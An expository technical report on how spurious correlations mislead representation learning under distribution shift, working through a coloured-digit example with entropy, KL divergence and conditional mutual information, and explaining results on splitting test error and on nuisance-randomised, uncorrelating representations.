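# Ranking learned representations under distribution shift: conditional mutual information, blocking and invariance

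## Background: why training data can rank representations wrongly

A machine-learning classifier predicts a label Y, such as the species in a photograph, from an input X, such as the photograph's pixels. Often, a function r first turns the input into a *representation* R = r(X), which keeps some features and drops others, and a predictor then works from R alone. Both stages are usually chosen by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which takes the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. This is sensible if future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. If they come from a different one, which is called *distribution shift*, a representation that performed very well in training can do worse than ignoring the input.

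Suppose a network is trained to distinguish cows from penguins. Most photographs show cows on grass and penguins near snow, so the network can get a low training loss by learning to detect grass and snow and relying little on the animal. It will then misclassify a cow in a snowy field as a penguin. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls the background a *nuisance*, written N here, meaning a variable whose relationship with the label can change between training and test. A dependence between features and label is *spurious* if it holds in training but may change later.

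An *environment*, E, labels the source or condition that a batch of data came from, and each environment has its own distribution. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow pictures from two countries, with green pasture behind 80% of the cows in one country and 90% in the other. The pasture is the nuisance and the country is the environment. The distinction matters in practice because, as Puli and colleagues point out, different environments require data from sufficiently different sources, whereas someone who knows the subject can name a nuisance within a single dataset.

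Cows on beaches are a real test case. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a commercial image tagger on three cow photographs. It recognised the cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, found no animal at all in a seaside picture, and got no further than "mammal" in another. Their main experiment used camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that stay in one place, so that the background hardly changes from picture to picture. A network trained on ten locations misclassified 19% of new animal pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine unfamiliar ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, which leaves the ratio between them slightly worse. (A new location also brings new lighting and sometimes a different camera, so these figures measure distribution shift in general. They don't isolate the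 background.)

That was in 2018, with networks that were small by current standards. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images and train on far more varied data, still have the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 124 multiple-choice questions about real images in which some cue points to a wrong answer. For example, a model judges a person to be wet because there is a lake nearby. All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best reached 37.9%. Selection explains part of this, since every question began as an error by GPT-4o, one of the 15, and was kept only if its cue lowered the score of at least one of three models by 30 points or more on synthetic images. Still, the same 15 models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious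 Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also starts from the co-occurrence of objects and backgrounds, and addresses how to remove such associations from trained models.

### A digit and a colour

Photographs are too complicated for exact calculation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore built a task from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by colouring each digit red or green so that the colour predicts the label in training and misleads at test time. Puli and colleagues used a version with a single training environment. If one throws away the pixels and keeps two binary features, what remains is small enough to work out by hand:

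- The label Y is a fair coin.
- The digit agrees with Y 75% of the time, in training and at test.
- The colour agrees with Y 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test.
- Digit and colour are independent given Y.

The input X is the pair of features, and the colour is the nuisance. The four representations to compare keep both features, only the colour, only the digit, or neither.

### The information quantities

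All the quantities below are averages of logarithms. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit.

The *entropy* H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) measures how uncertain Y is. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|R) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once you know R.

The *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)], measures how far a prediction q lies from the true distribution p. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when q = p. It is not symmetric. Giving a tiny probability to an outcome that often happens makes the divergence very large, while giving a substantial probability to an outcome that rarely happens increases it much less.

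*Mutual information*, I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R), measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about Y on average. *Conditional mutual information*, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A on average when C is already known. It is zero exactly when A and B are *conditionally independent* given C, meaning that p(a,b|c) = p(a|c) p(b|c). In that case, B doesn't help predict A once C is known.

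In the training data the digit and the colour agree 70% of the time, so each gives some information about the other. The label Y is the only source of that agreement, so conditioning on Y removes the dependence, and I(digit; colour | Y) = 0.

Less obviously, conditioning can also create a dependence. Let A and B be the results of two independent fair coin tosses, and let S be the number of heads. Because the tosses are independent, I(A;B) = 0. If S is known to be 0 or 2, both results are known, so B adds no information about A. If S is 1, which happens half the time, exactly one coin landed heads, so learning B determines A and provides 1 bit. Averaging over S gives I(A;B|S) = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 bits. S is a *common effect* of the two tosses, and conditioning on a common effect generally makes its independent causes dependent.

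In representation learning, A corresponds to the label, B to the nuisance and S to an image feature that mixes them. Puli and colleagues describe the nuisance as a source of noise in such a feature, so knowing its value removes the noise and improves the prediction of the label. Their theory starts from a distribution in which label and nuisance are independent, but this independence does not make every feature safe to use, because some features mix the two.

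Two identities connect these quantities. The *chain rule*,

I(Y; R₁,R₂) = I(Y;R₁) + I(Y;R₂|R₁),

splits the information in a pair into what one member gives and what the other adds to it. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, use the chain rule to measure distribution shift itself. They introduce a variable T that records whether an example belongs to training or to test, and write

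I(X,Y;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X).

The total on the left measures how much T reveals about an example and its label. The term I(X;T) is *covariate shift*, the change in which inputs occur, and I(Y;T|X) is *concept shift*, the change in the label's distribution for a given input. If T's two values are equally likely, the digit-and-colour example has 0.531 bits of distribution shift. Covariate shift accounts for 0.119 bits, because digit and colour agree in 70% of training examples but only 30% of test examples. The other 0.412 bits are concept shift, because the best prediction for a red 7 differs between training and test.

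The *data-processing inequality* bounds what any representation can achieve. If R = r(X), then I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;X), so no processing of the input can add information about the label. This follows from the chain rule. Since R is a function of X, the pair (X,R) carries the same information as X, hence

I(Y;X) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;X|R),

and the last term cannot be negative. It is the information the representation has thrown away.

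### Log loss is KL divergence plus a constant

Classifiers usually train on the *log loss*, −log₂ q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability that the model gave to the label that actually occurred. A confident correct prediction costs close to nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. To see what the average measures, multiply and divide by the true conditional probability p(y|x) inside the logarithm:

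E[−log₂ q(Y|X)] = E[−log₂ p(Y|X)] + E[log₂ (p(Y|X)/q(Y|X))] = H(Y|X) + E[KL(p(Y|X) ‖ q(Y|X))].

Only the KL term depends on the model q. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that would remain even for a predictor that knew the true distribution. So on any one distribution, expected log loss and expected KL divergence rank models in the same order. Puli and colleagues define the *performance* of a model as the negative of its expected KL divergence on the test distribution, so higher is better. Nobody knows p(Y|X) for real images, so we can't compute the divergence directly, but we can estimate the expected log loss from labelled samples. Federici and colleagues estimate their training and test errors this way, up to the unknown constant H(Y|X).

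The constant H(Y|X) depends on the distribution, so test loss minus training loss is a difference in KL divergence only if H(Y|X) is the same under both distributions.

On the training distribution, the best predictor from R is the true conditional p(Y|R), and its expected loss is H(Y|R) = H(Y) − I(Y;R). Ranking representations by training loss therefore ranks them by how much information they give about the label in training. By the data-processing inequality, no representation can achieve a lower expected training loss than the whole input, so training loss alone never gives a reason to discard any of the input. This leaves aside overfitting, which comes from having too few samples and would vanish with unlimited data.

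### The two rankings

For each representation in the digit-and-colour example, we freeze the predictor that is optimal in training and compute its expected loss on both distributions.

With no features, the predictor gives each label probability ½, so its loss is 1 bit on both the training and test distributions. With the digit alone, it gives probability 0.75 to the label that matches the digit. Its loss is then 0.75 · log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 · log₂(1/0.25) = 0.811 bits on both distributions, because the relationship between digit and label doesn't change.

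A predictor that sees only the colour gives probability 0.9 to the label that matches it. In training, its log loss is 0.152 bits on the nine in ten examples where the label matches the colour and 3.322 bits on the rest, an average of 0.469 bits. At test, only one in ten labels matches the colour, so the average loss rises to 0.1 · 0.152 + 0.9 · 3.322 = 3.005 bits.

With both features, Bayes' rule on the training distribution gives two cases. When digit and colour agree, the predictor puts probability 27/28, about 0.964, on the label they both indicate. When they disagree, the colour wins: the label that matches the colour gets 0.75. The training loss is 0.399 bits. At test there are four possibilities for the true label:

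- it matches the digit and not the colour, 67.5% of the time, at a cost of 2 bits;
- it matches neither, 22.5% of the time, at a cost of 4.807 bits;
- it matches both, 7.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.052 bits;
- it matches the colour and not the digit, 2.5% of the time, at a cost of 0.415 bits.

The average is 2.446 bits.

| Representation kept | Training loss (bits) | Test loss (bits) | Expected KL divergence at test (bits) |
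|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 0.399 | 2.446 | 2.047 |
| Colour | 0.469 | 3.005 | 2.606 |
| Digit | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.412 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.601 |

The last column is the test loss minus H(Y|X). H(Y|X) is 0.399 bits in both training and test, because a colour that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time to anyone who knows about the reversal. The test inputs therefore contain as much information about the label as the training inputs did, but the frozen predictor still uses colour as if the relationship had not reversed.

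In training, the order from best to worst is both features, colour alone, digit alone, nothing. At test, it is digit alone, nothing, both features, colour alone. Four of the six pairwise comparisons are reversed, and each of these is between a representation that keeps the colour and one that drops it. In the two comparisons that stay the same (both features against colour alone, and digit alone against nothing), the representations differ only by the digit.

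Neural networks trained on the actual coloured images perform much as calculated. Both predictors given the colour always follow it, so they should be right 90% of the time in training and 10% at test, and Puli and colleagues measured 90% and 10% for ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues measured 87.4% and 17.1% in their version, where the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The two colour-following predictors have the same accuracy but different log losses, because the one that also uses the digit is less confident in many of its mistakes. Federici and colleagues prefer the log loss because it detects over- and under-confidence. In their own versions of the task, the predictor restricted to the digit had a lower test loss than those that used the colour or the whole picture.

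### What one distribution cannot reveal

The training data could not have shown that the colour was the feature to drop. Suppose the colour had been the stable feature, agreeing with the label 90% of the time in both training and test, and the digit's agreement had fallen from 75% in training to 25% at test. The training distribution and the four trained predictors would be exactly the same, but the test losses would be 0.469 bits for the colour, 0.703 for both features, 1 for no features and 1.604 for the digit. The digit, which was the best representation in the original case, would be the worst in this one. No statistic of the training distribution can choose correctly in both cases, because it takes the same value in both.

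*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about data pooled from several environments. In its example, the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time and the colour agrees 85% of the time. Two different processes produce the same joint distribution when their two environments are pooled in equal parts. In the first, the digit's agreement is 75% in both environments, while the colour's is 80% in one and 90% in the other. In the second, the colour's agreement is 85% in both environments, while the digit's is 80% in one and 70% in the other. Theorem 1 extends this to a general class of data-generating processes. It shows that, from the joint distribution of input and label alone, one can always construct a different set of "invariant" features that accounts for the data equally well.

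The difficulty also affects working methods. EIIL, an existing method, guesses the environments from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model. It reached 67.2% test accuracy on coloured digits where the digit was the stable feature, but 17.8% on a matching dataset where colour was. A method with access to the true environment labels scored 66.4% and 84.7% on the same datasets. EIIL had a built-in bias towards one kind of answer, which happened to be right for the usual benchmark.

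The information needed to rank the representations correctly therefore has to come from outside the pooled data. Often someone had that information and discarded it. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the original handwriting data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST shuffled it so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass, but it destroys the evidence of what varies from writer to writer. If the environment labels are kept, an analyst can see that the colour's agreement with the label changes from 80% to 90% between environments while the digit's stays the same.

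However, environment labels help only if the environments differ in the right way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a linear model with Gaussian variables and defines a separation parameter γ, which measures how much the average spurious features, given the stable ones, differ between environments. When γ = 0, the stable part of the input can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. When γ is positive and the environments together disturb every spurious direction, identification becomes possible, and in one setting the paper studies, the number of samples needed scales as 1/γ². A few environments that differ in this way can therefore help more than many similar ones, such as ten cameras that all film cows in green pastures.

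Alternatively, one environment can suffice if the analyst knows which nuisance will change, such as the background, and can record it for each training image. This knowledge comes from the subject matter, and the analyst cannot confirm it from the training distribution. For example, radiologists know that the edges of a chest X-ray carry no sign of pneumonia.

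## Splitting test error into lost information and a changed label relationship

In this section, "error" means the expected KL divergence from the true label distribution to the model's prediction, so test error is performance with its sign reversed. In the digit-and-colour example, the predictor that keeps both features has a test error of 2.047 bits, and the predictor that keeps only the digit has one of 0.412 bits. Federici and colleagues explain such gaps by dividing test error into two parts. One is the information about the label that the representation discards, and the other is the error from using what remains as if its relationship with the label had not changed.

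The analysis starts from a single pool of examples, where T = 1 for those selected for training and T = 0 for those seen at test. The selection can depend on the input, the label, the environment or chance. For example, a hospital that trains a model on its own scans for use at other hospitals has selected by environment, while someone who trains only on sharp photographs has selected by input.

The identity given earlier, which splits distribution shift into covariate shift and concept shift, comes from factoring the joint distribution inside the logarithm:

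I(X,Y;T) = E[log₂ (p(X,Y|T)/p(X,Y))]
= E[log₂ (p(X|T)/p(X))] + E[log₂ (p(Y|X,T)/p(Y|X))]
= I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X).

Distributions written without T describe the whole pool. The second term, concept shift, is itself an expected KL divergence. It measures how far the label's distribution in an example's own set is from the label's distribution in the pool.

For the coloured digits with equal numbers of training and test examples, the concept shift of 0.412 bits is the difference between two amounts of uncertainty about the label. When the training and test examples are pooled, the colour agrees with the label half the time and is useless, so the best prediction uses the digit alone and leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty. Within either half of the pool, the digit and colour together leave 0.399 bits.

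### Why a good fit in training costs something at test

Let q(y|x) be any predictor. Multiplying and dividing by p(y|x,t) inside the logarithm, as in the derivation of log loss above, gives an exact relation between its two errors:

P(T=1) · training error + P(T=0) · test error = I(Y;T|X) + E[KL(p(Y|X) ‖ q(Y|X))].

The last term is the predictor's distance from the pooled label distribution, and it cannot be negative. Let α be the smaller of the two selection probabilities. Neither weight on the left is larger than 1 − α, so replacing both weights by 1 − α can only increase the left side. Dividing by 1 − α then gives Proposition 1 of Federici and colleagues:

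training error + test error ≥ I(Y;T|X) / (1 − α).

A flexible model with enough data can match p(Y|X,T=1) almost exactly, which brings its training error close to zero. The bound then applies almost entirely to the test error. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only improves the match to the training distribution.

With even odds, the lower bound on the sum of the training and test errors in the example is 0.412/0.5, or 0.825 bits with the numerator unrounded. The predictor trained on both features has a training error of 0 and a test error of 2.047, so its sum is well above the bound. The digit predictor has an error of 0.412 on each set and meets the bound exactly, because it is the best predictor for the pool. Since the bound applies only to the sum, it can't distinguish the predictor that fails at test from one fitted to the test distribution, which would have the same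 two errors in reverse. A poor fit in training also doesn't guarantee a good fit at test. Predicting ½ for everything gives an error of 0.601 on both sets.

The selection odds affect the bound but not either error, so an analyst is free to use even odds, which always give the strongest bound. If 90% of the pool went into training instead, the concept shift in the example would fall to 0.168 bits and the bound to 0.186. Concept-shift figures for different datasets are comparable only if the odds match.

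Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, replace the binary T with a variable D that can stand for any number of domains, which this report calls environments. In their version of the proposition, which drops the factor 1 − α, the error of any predictor, averaged over the domains, is at least I(Y;D|X). They conclude that a model which fits its training domains well must have a positive error in test domains if there is concept shift. That holds if the shift is between training and test. If the training domains already disagree, as when colour matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in another, no single predictor of Y from X fits them all, and some of the error is visible during training.

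### The two parts of the test error

Proposition 1 treats the predictor as a function of the whole input. To compare representations, suppose that the predictor works from R and has the form q(y|r). For any test example,

log₂ [p(y|x)/q(y|r)] = log₂ [p(y|x)/p(y|r)] + log₂ [p(y|r)/q(y|r)],

where every p is the true distribution at test. Averaging the first term on the right over the test data gives I(X;Y|R), the information about the label that was in the input and is missing from R. Averaging the second gives the *latent test error*, the divergence from the true label distribution given R to the one the model uses. Proposition 2 is the resulting statement:

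test error ≤ I(X;Y|R) on test data + latent test error,

with equality if R is a deterministic function of X, as it is throughout the example.

The relation is an inequality because an encoder may add random noise, so that one input can produce several values of R. The model's prediction for an input is then the average of q(y|r) over those values, and averaging cancels some of the mistakes. In an extreme case, the label is a fair coin flip independent of the input, the encoder outputs a random bit, and the predictor gives probability 0.9 to whichever label matches the bit. The latent error is 0.737 bits, but the averaged prediction is ½ for each label, which matches the true probabilities.

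The split for the four representations comes out as follows, with concept shift at even odds in the last column.

| Representation kept | Lost information (bits) | Latent test error (bits) | Test error (bits) | Concept shift I(Y;T\|R) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 0 | 2.047 | 2.047 | 0.412 |
| Colour | 0.070 | 2.536 | 2.606 | 0.531 |
| Digit | 0.412 | 0 | 0.412 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.601 | 0 | 0.601 | 0 |

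The lost information is H(Y|R) − H(Y|X) on the test data. For the digit, this is 0.811 − 0.399 = 0.412 bits. For the colour, it is 0.469 − 0.399 = 0.070 bits, because colour is still the more informative feature after its relationship with the label reverses. The latent error for colour is the divergence from a distribution that gives the matching label 10% probability to one that gives it 90%, which is 0.8 · log₂ 9 = 2.536 bits.

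The digit predictor and the one that always predicts ½ have no latent error and differ only in how much information they discard. The other two discard little or no information, and nearly all their error is latent. Dropping the colour from the full input loses 0.412 bits of information but removes 2.047 bits of latent error.

Dropping the colour helps only because its relationship with the label reverses so completely. Suppose the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time at test, down from 90%. The predictor trained on both features would have a log loss of 0.655 bits, still lower than the digit's 0.811. The two losses are equal when the colour's agreement at test is about 74%. Above that, keeping the spurious feature gives a lower loss, even though the trained predictor relies on it too heavily. *When Shift Happens* (2025) discusses similar evidence from practice that ordinary training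 can rival methods built for distribution shift, and that it improves when it uses all the available input variables. The digit's zero latent error therefore doesn't justify dropping every feature that might shift, because the choice depends on both how much information a feature adds and how far its relationship with the label changes.

### Dropping features can lower concept shift or raise it

From the full input, dropping the colour lowers the concept shift from 0.412 bits to 0, and dropping the digit raises it to 0.531. It may seem odd that it can rise at all, since a function of X cannot contain more information than X. The chain rule shows where the increase comes from. Expand I(X,Y;T|R) in both orders, remembering that R is a function of X, and rearrange:

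I(Y;T|R) = I(Y;T|X) + I(X;T|R) − I(X;T|R,Y).

The middle term on the right is the covariate shift in the features that R discards. Once those features are gone, their shift is no longer visible in the input, but it can reappear as a change in how the label depends on R. The last term subtracts the part of the discarded shift that remains when the label is known.

In the example, each feature on its own has the same distribution in both sets, so all 0.119 bits of covariate shift lie in the combination of the two, and the middle term is 0.119 whichever feature we discard. If we discard the digit, the last term is zero because the digit's relationship with the label never changed, and the concept shift is 0.412 + 0.119 = 0.531. If we discard the colour, the last term is 0.531 because the colour's relationship with the label is what changed, and the concept shift is 0.412 + 0.119 − 0.531 = 0.

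A disagreement between digit and colour suggests that the example comes from the test set, where the relationship between colour and label is reversed. Someone who knew about the reversal could use that hint, but they would need to see the digit as well as the colour.

The coloured-digit dataset of Federici and colleagues has two training environments and twice as much training data as test data, but its concept shifts rank in the same order. Converted from nats to bits, they are 0.408 for the colour, 0.316 for the picture and 0 for the digit.

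The covariate shift of a representation, I(R;T), can be computed without labels, but minimising it does not separate the best representation from the worst. In the example, it is zero for the digit, for the colour and for no features. Dong and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses such as the error rate, a small I(R;D) limits the chance of a large increase in loss on test domains. Their bound also contains twice the lowest average loss that any single predictor from R can achieve across the domains, divided by the size of the increase. For colour, with training and test as two equally likely domains, that lowest average is a 50% error rate, so the bound on the probability is at least 1 and gives no guarantee. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend matching the distributions of representations when label noise is low.

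### Bounding the latent error where training has examples

Proposition 2 leaves open how large the latent test error can get. Proposition 3 addresses this with a gentler measure of distance, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. To compute it for two distributions p and q, take their average m = (p + q)/2 and then

JSD(p,q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds 1 bit. Unlike KL divergence, its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

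Fix a value r of the representation that occurs in both training and test. The direct route runs from the true label distribution at test to the model's prediction. The detour passes through the true label distribution in training. The first leg of the detour is concept shift at r, and the second is the model's failure to fit its own training data at r. This gives

√JSD(p(Y|r,T=0), q(Y|r)) ≤ √[I(Y;T|R=r) / (2α_r)] + √[½ KL(p(Y|r,T=1) ‖ q(Y|r))],

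where α_r is the smaller of the two selection probabilities among examples with R = r. (The proof in the paper's appendix establishes the first leg on average over R, using the overall α. At a single value r, the odds that count are the ones at that value.)

If there is no concept shift at r and the model fits the training data there, the right side is zero, so the model is also correct at test time. This is why the digit predictor has no latent error. For the colour, which the model also fits perfectly, the bound and the actual Jensen–Shannon divergence are both 0.531 bits.

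That number is much smaller than the table's latent error of 2.536 bits because it uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, while the table uses KL divergence. The two can differ widely. If the colour agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in training and 0.1% at test, the Jensen–Shannon divergence would be 0.989 bits and the KL divergence 9.94. The appendix gives conversions between them, but these depend on the largest ratio between a label's true test probability and the model's probability for it. If the model gives zero probability to a label that then occurs, its log loss is infinite, regardless of the limit in Proposition 3.

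### Inputs that training never covers

The restriction to values that occur in both sets is necessary because p(Y|r,T=1) is undefined if r never occurs in training, so it can't serve as the intermediate step. The training loss doesn't depend on what the model predicts at such an r, so a predictor can fit the training data perfectly and give any answer there.

The concept shift term can be zero even when the relationship between digit and label changes. In a modified version of the example, every training digit is red and every test digit is green, and the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in training and 25% at test. Colour then determines T, so T adds no information about Y once X is known, and I(Y;T|X) = 0. The identity therefore counts the entire 1-bit shift as covariate shift, and the lower bound in Proposition 1 is zero. The bound is correct because a predictor could follow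 one rule for red digits and the opposite rule for green ones, but the training data contain no green digits from which to learn the second rule. A model that ignores colour and follows the digit has a test error of 0.792 bits.

Here, dropping the colour makes the concept shift measurable, because both digit values occur in both sets. The concept shift given the digit alone is 0.189 bits, and Proposition 3 applies.

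*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) makes a related criticism of an older family of error bounds. Those bounds measure concept shift by averaging the difference between the training and test labelling rules over the inputs of one set. Where the other set has no inputs, its labelling rule can take any value without contradicting its distribution, so the average is arbitrary and no sample can estimate it. I(Y;T|X) is not arbitrary, because the joint distribution of X, Y and T determines it, but inputs that appear in only one set contribute zero to it. For a practitioner the zero may be worse, because it can be mistaken for evidence that the labelling rule is unchanged.

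Their replacement compares training inputs with nearby test inputs. They pair the inputs using *entropic optimal transport*, which moves the training inputs onto the test inputs while keeping the movement small, and adds a penalty that makes the solution unique. The concept shift is the average distance between the label distributions within a pair. In the red-and-green example, if the penalty is small, each red digit pairs mostly with the same digit in green. The label's probability differs by 0.5 within such a pair, so the measure clearly detects the reversal.

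The method also assumes a meaningful distance between inputs, which someone must supply. The resulting error bound needs a predictor and a loss that change at a limited rate. For log loss, this means keeping the predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1. These requirements seem reasonable for a diagnosis after the fact, though the method still needs labels from the test distribution.

### What has to stand in for the test data

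Both terms in Proposition 2 are averages over test data, and concept shift compares test labels with training labels, so the training set alone is enough to compute only their training counterparts. In the example, each representation happens to lose the same amount of information at test as in training, because a complete reversal leaves a feature equally informative. The latent training error is zero for all four predictors, but the latent test error ranges from 0 to 2.536 bits and overturns the ranking.

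An analyst with all the training data and the unlabelled test inputs could tell that something had changed, but still not which feature to drop. Digit and colour agree in 30% of the test inputs, compared with 70% in training. The test figure would also be 30% if the digit had reversed and the colour had stayed reliable, as in the alternative case described earlier.

Some other variable therefore has to replace T. If the training data carry environment labels, E can do so. Federici and colleagues bound I(Y;T|R) by quantities that involve E, on assumptions about how the selection worked. Dong and colleagues do something similar for covariate shift. Minimising I(R;D) would require test-domain samples, which are unavailable during training, so they match the representations of the training domains to each other as a proxy. They argue that the proxy stays close to the target if the trained model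 depends little on any one training domain.

Puli and colleagues replace T with a recorded nuisance and ask which representations would keep working under every possible change in the relationship between the nuisance and the label.

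## Representations that leave label and nuisance independent

Knowing which nuisance will change is useful only if you also know what will stay the same. Puli and colleagues specify this by describing every distribution the model may meet. Each has the form

p_D(Y,N,X) = p(Y) p_D(N|Y) p(X|Y,N),

where D labels the distribution. They call the set of these distributions a *nuisance-varying family*, and both the training and the test distribution belong to it. All members share p(Y), the frequencies of the labels, and p(X|Y,N), the distribution of inputs for a given label and nuisance. Only p_D(N|Y) changes. For cows and penguins, this means that the proportion of cows and the appearance of a cow on snow are fixed, while the share of cows that stand on snow can vary. There is one more condition: p_D(N|Y) must be positive everywhere, so every background can occur with every animal.

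The digit-and-colour example becomes such a family if the colour's agreement with the label can be anything strictly between 0 and 100%.

The aim is to learn a predictor from one member and have it perform acceptably on all of them. Perf(q) denotes the performance of a predictor q on a test member, measured by the negative expected KL divergence introduced earlier. The gap in performance between two predictors on the same member is the gap in their log losses. The natural baseline predicts the label frequencies, p(Y), for every input.

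### Randomising the nuisance

If the trouble comes from the dependence between label and nuisance, an obvious remedy is to train on a distribution without that dependence. Puli and colleagues define the *nuisance-randomised distribution* as

p⊥(Y,N,X) = p(Y) p_tr(N) p(X|Y,N),

where p_tr(N) is the distribution of the nuisance in training. Under p⊥, a cow is as likely as a penguin to stand on snow, and the pictures for each combination look the same as before. Nobody has to photograph these animals again in principle, though estimating p⊥ from the original data is a task of its own.

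Randomisation is enough when each feature carries either the label or the nuisance, but not both. Let X consist of X_Y, a noisy function of the label, and X_N, a noisy function of the nuisance, with separate noise. Bayes' rule then gives

p⊥(y|x_Y,x_N) ∝ p(y) p(x_Y|y) Σₙ p_tr(n) p(x_N|n).

The sum at the end is the same for every label, so it cancels, and the prediction depends only on x_Y. In the digit-and-colour example, the colour agrees with the label half the time under p⊥. A predictor fitted under p⊥ therefore uses only the digit, and its log loss is 0.811 bits on every member.

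This argument fails for mixed features. Suppose Y indicates whether a patient has a disease and N indicates whether the hospital used a high-resolution scanner. The only available feature, R, is whether a certain mark is visible on the scan. The mark is visible exactly when the patient has the disease and the scanner is high-resolution, so R = Y AND N. Let Y and N be independent fair coin flips under p⊥.

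A mark proves that the patient has the disease. No mark, which happens three quarters of the time, leaves three equally likely combinations of disease and scanner, and the patient has the disease in one of them. The p⊥ predictor therefore gives the disease probability 1/3 when there is no mark, and the remaining uncertainty is H(Y|R) = 0.75 · 0.918 = 0.689 bits. Someone who also knew the scanner would do better. With the good scanner, the presence or absence of the mark settles the matter. With the poor one, the mark never appears and the patient's disease status is still a coin flip. The average uncertainty is then 0.5 bits, so

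I(Y;N|R) = 0.689 − 0.5 = 0.189 bits.

The nuisance alone does not help predict the label, but it does once R is known. This is the common-effect problem from the coin-toss example, with the label and nuisance as the two causes and R as their effect.

The probability of 1/3 averages over a scanner for which the absence of a mark rules out the disease and one for which it is uninformative. It is correct only if both kinds of scanner are equally common among the sick. Suppose that at test the scanner variable agrees with the label just 1% of the time, so nearly all the sick patients get the poor scanner. Then 49.5% of cases are sick patients without a mark, each with a loss of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Another 50% are healthy patients, each with a loss of 0.585 bits, and the remaining 0.5% have zero loss. The average loss is 1.077 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing. Guessing has the lower loss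 whenever the agreement is below about 10.7%.

### Which representations qualify

To rule out such failures, Puli and colleagues require the representation R to be *uncorrelating*, meaning that I(Y;N|R) = 0 under p⊥. Once R is known, the nuisance then gives no further information about the label. The visible mark is not uncorrelating, since its I(Y;N|R) is 0.189 bits. The digit is, because its distribution depends only on the label.

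Even a constant representation satisfies the definition, since label and nuisance are already independent under p⊥. Any representation that reveals N exactly also satisfies it, because N then adds no information beyond the representation. All four representations in the digit-and-colour example are therefore uncorrelating, including the colour alone. The colour predictor that lost 3.005 bits at test was the training conditional p_tr(Y|R). The p⊥ predictor from colour instead gives each label probability ½ and loses 1 bit on every member. The guarantee applies to an uncorrelating representation used with its p⊥ predictor and doesn't extend to a predictor fitted by ordinary training.

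Discarding information can also stop a representation from being uncorrelating. If the input records which scanner the hospital used, the pair (mark, scanner) is uncorrelating, and its p⊥ predictor loses 0.5 bits whenever each scanner serves half of the patients. Dropping the scanner leaves only the mark, which isn't uncorrelating. Mixed features are thus dangerous only to the extent that the rest of the representation doesn't reveal the nuisance. If the nuisance is defined as certain pixels of the image, such as the parts of a chest X-ray outside the lungs that Puli and colleagues use, the whole image is uncorrelating by definition. A network still has to estimate p⊥(Y|X) accurately from a finite sample.

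### Why the guarantee holds

Lemma 1 shows that the p⊥ predictor from an uncorrelating representation does at least as well as guessing on every member of the family.

Start with the gain over guessing on a test member. H(Y|X) is the same for both predictors, so it cancels, leaving

Perf(p⊥(Y|R)) − Perf(p(Y)) = E_te[log (p⊥(Y|R)/p(Y))].

Because R is uncorrelating, p⊥(y|r) equals p⊥(y|r,n) for every nuisance value n that can occur with r. Apply Bayes' rule to the latter, using the fact that p⊥(y|n) = p(y):

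p⊥(y|r) = p⊥(y|r,n) = p(y) p(r|y,n) / m(r|n), where m(r|n) = Σ_y′ p(y′) p(r|y′,n).

Here m(r|n) is the distribution of the representation at nuisance value n, averaged over labels. Every term on the right-hand side is the same for all members of the family. Dividing by p(y) turns the ratio inside the logarithm into p(r|y,n)/m(r|n).

At test, R given Y and N still follows p(r|y,n), since R is a function of X and p(X|Y,N) has not changed. Averaging over R first therefore gives a KL divergence, and

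gain = E_te(Y,N)[KL(p(R|Y,N) ‖ m(R|N))] ≥ 0.

The test distribution enters only through the frequencies of the label-nuisance pairs. Those frequencies weight a set of divergences, none of which can be negative, so no change in p(N|Y) can make the gain negative. For the digit, every divergence is that from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.5), or 0.189 bits, which is the difference between 1 bit and 0.811. (It is a coincidence that this equals the figure for the visible mark.)

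The proof fails for the visible mark at the second step because p⊥(y|r) averages conditionals that differ between the two scanners, and no single nuisance value gives the same ratio.

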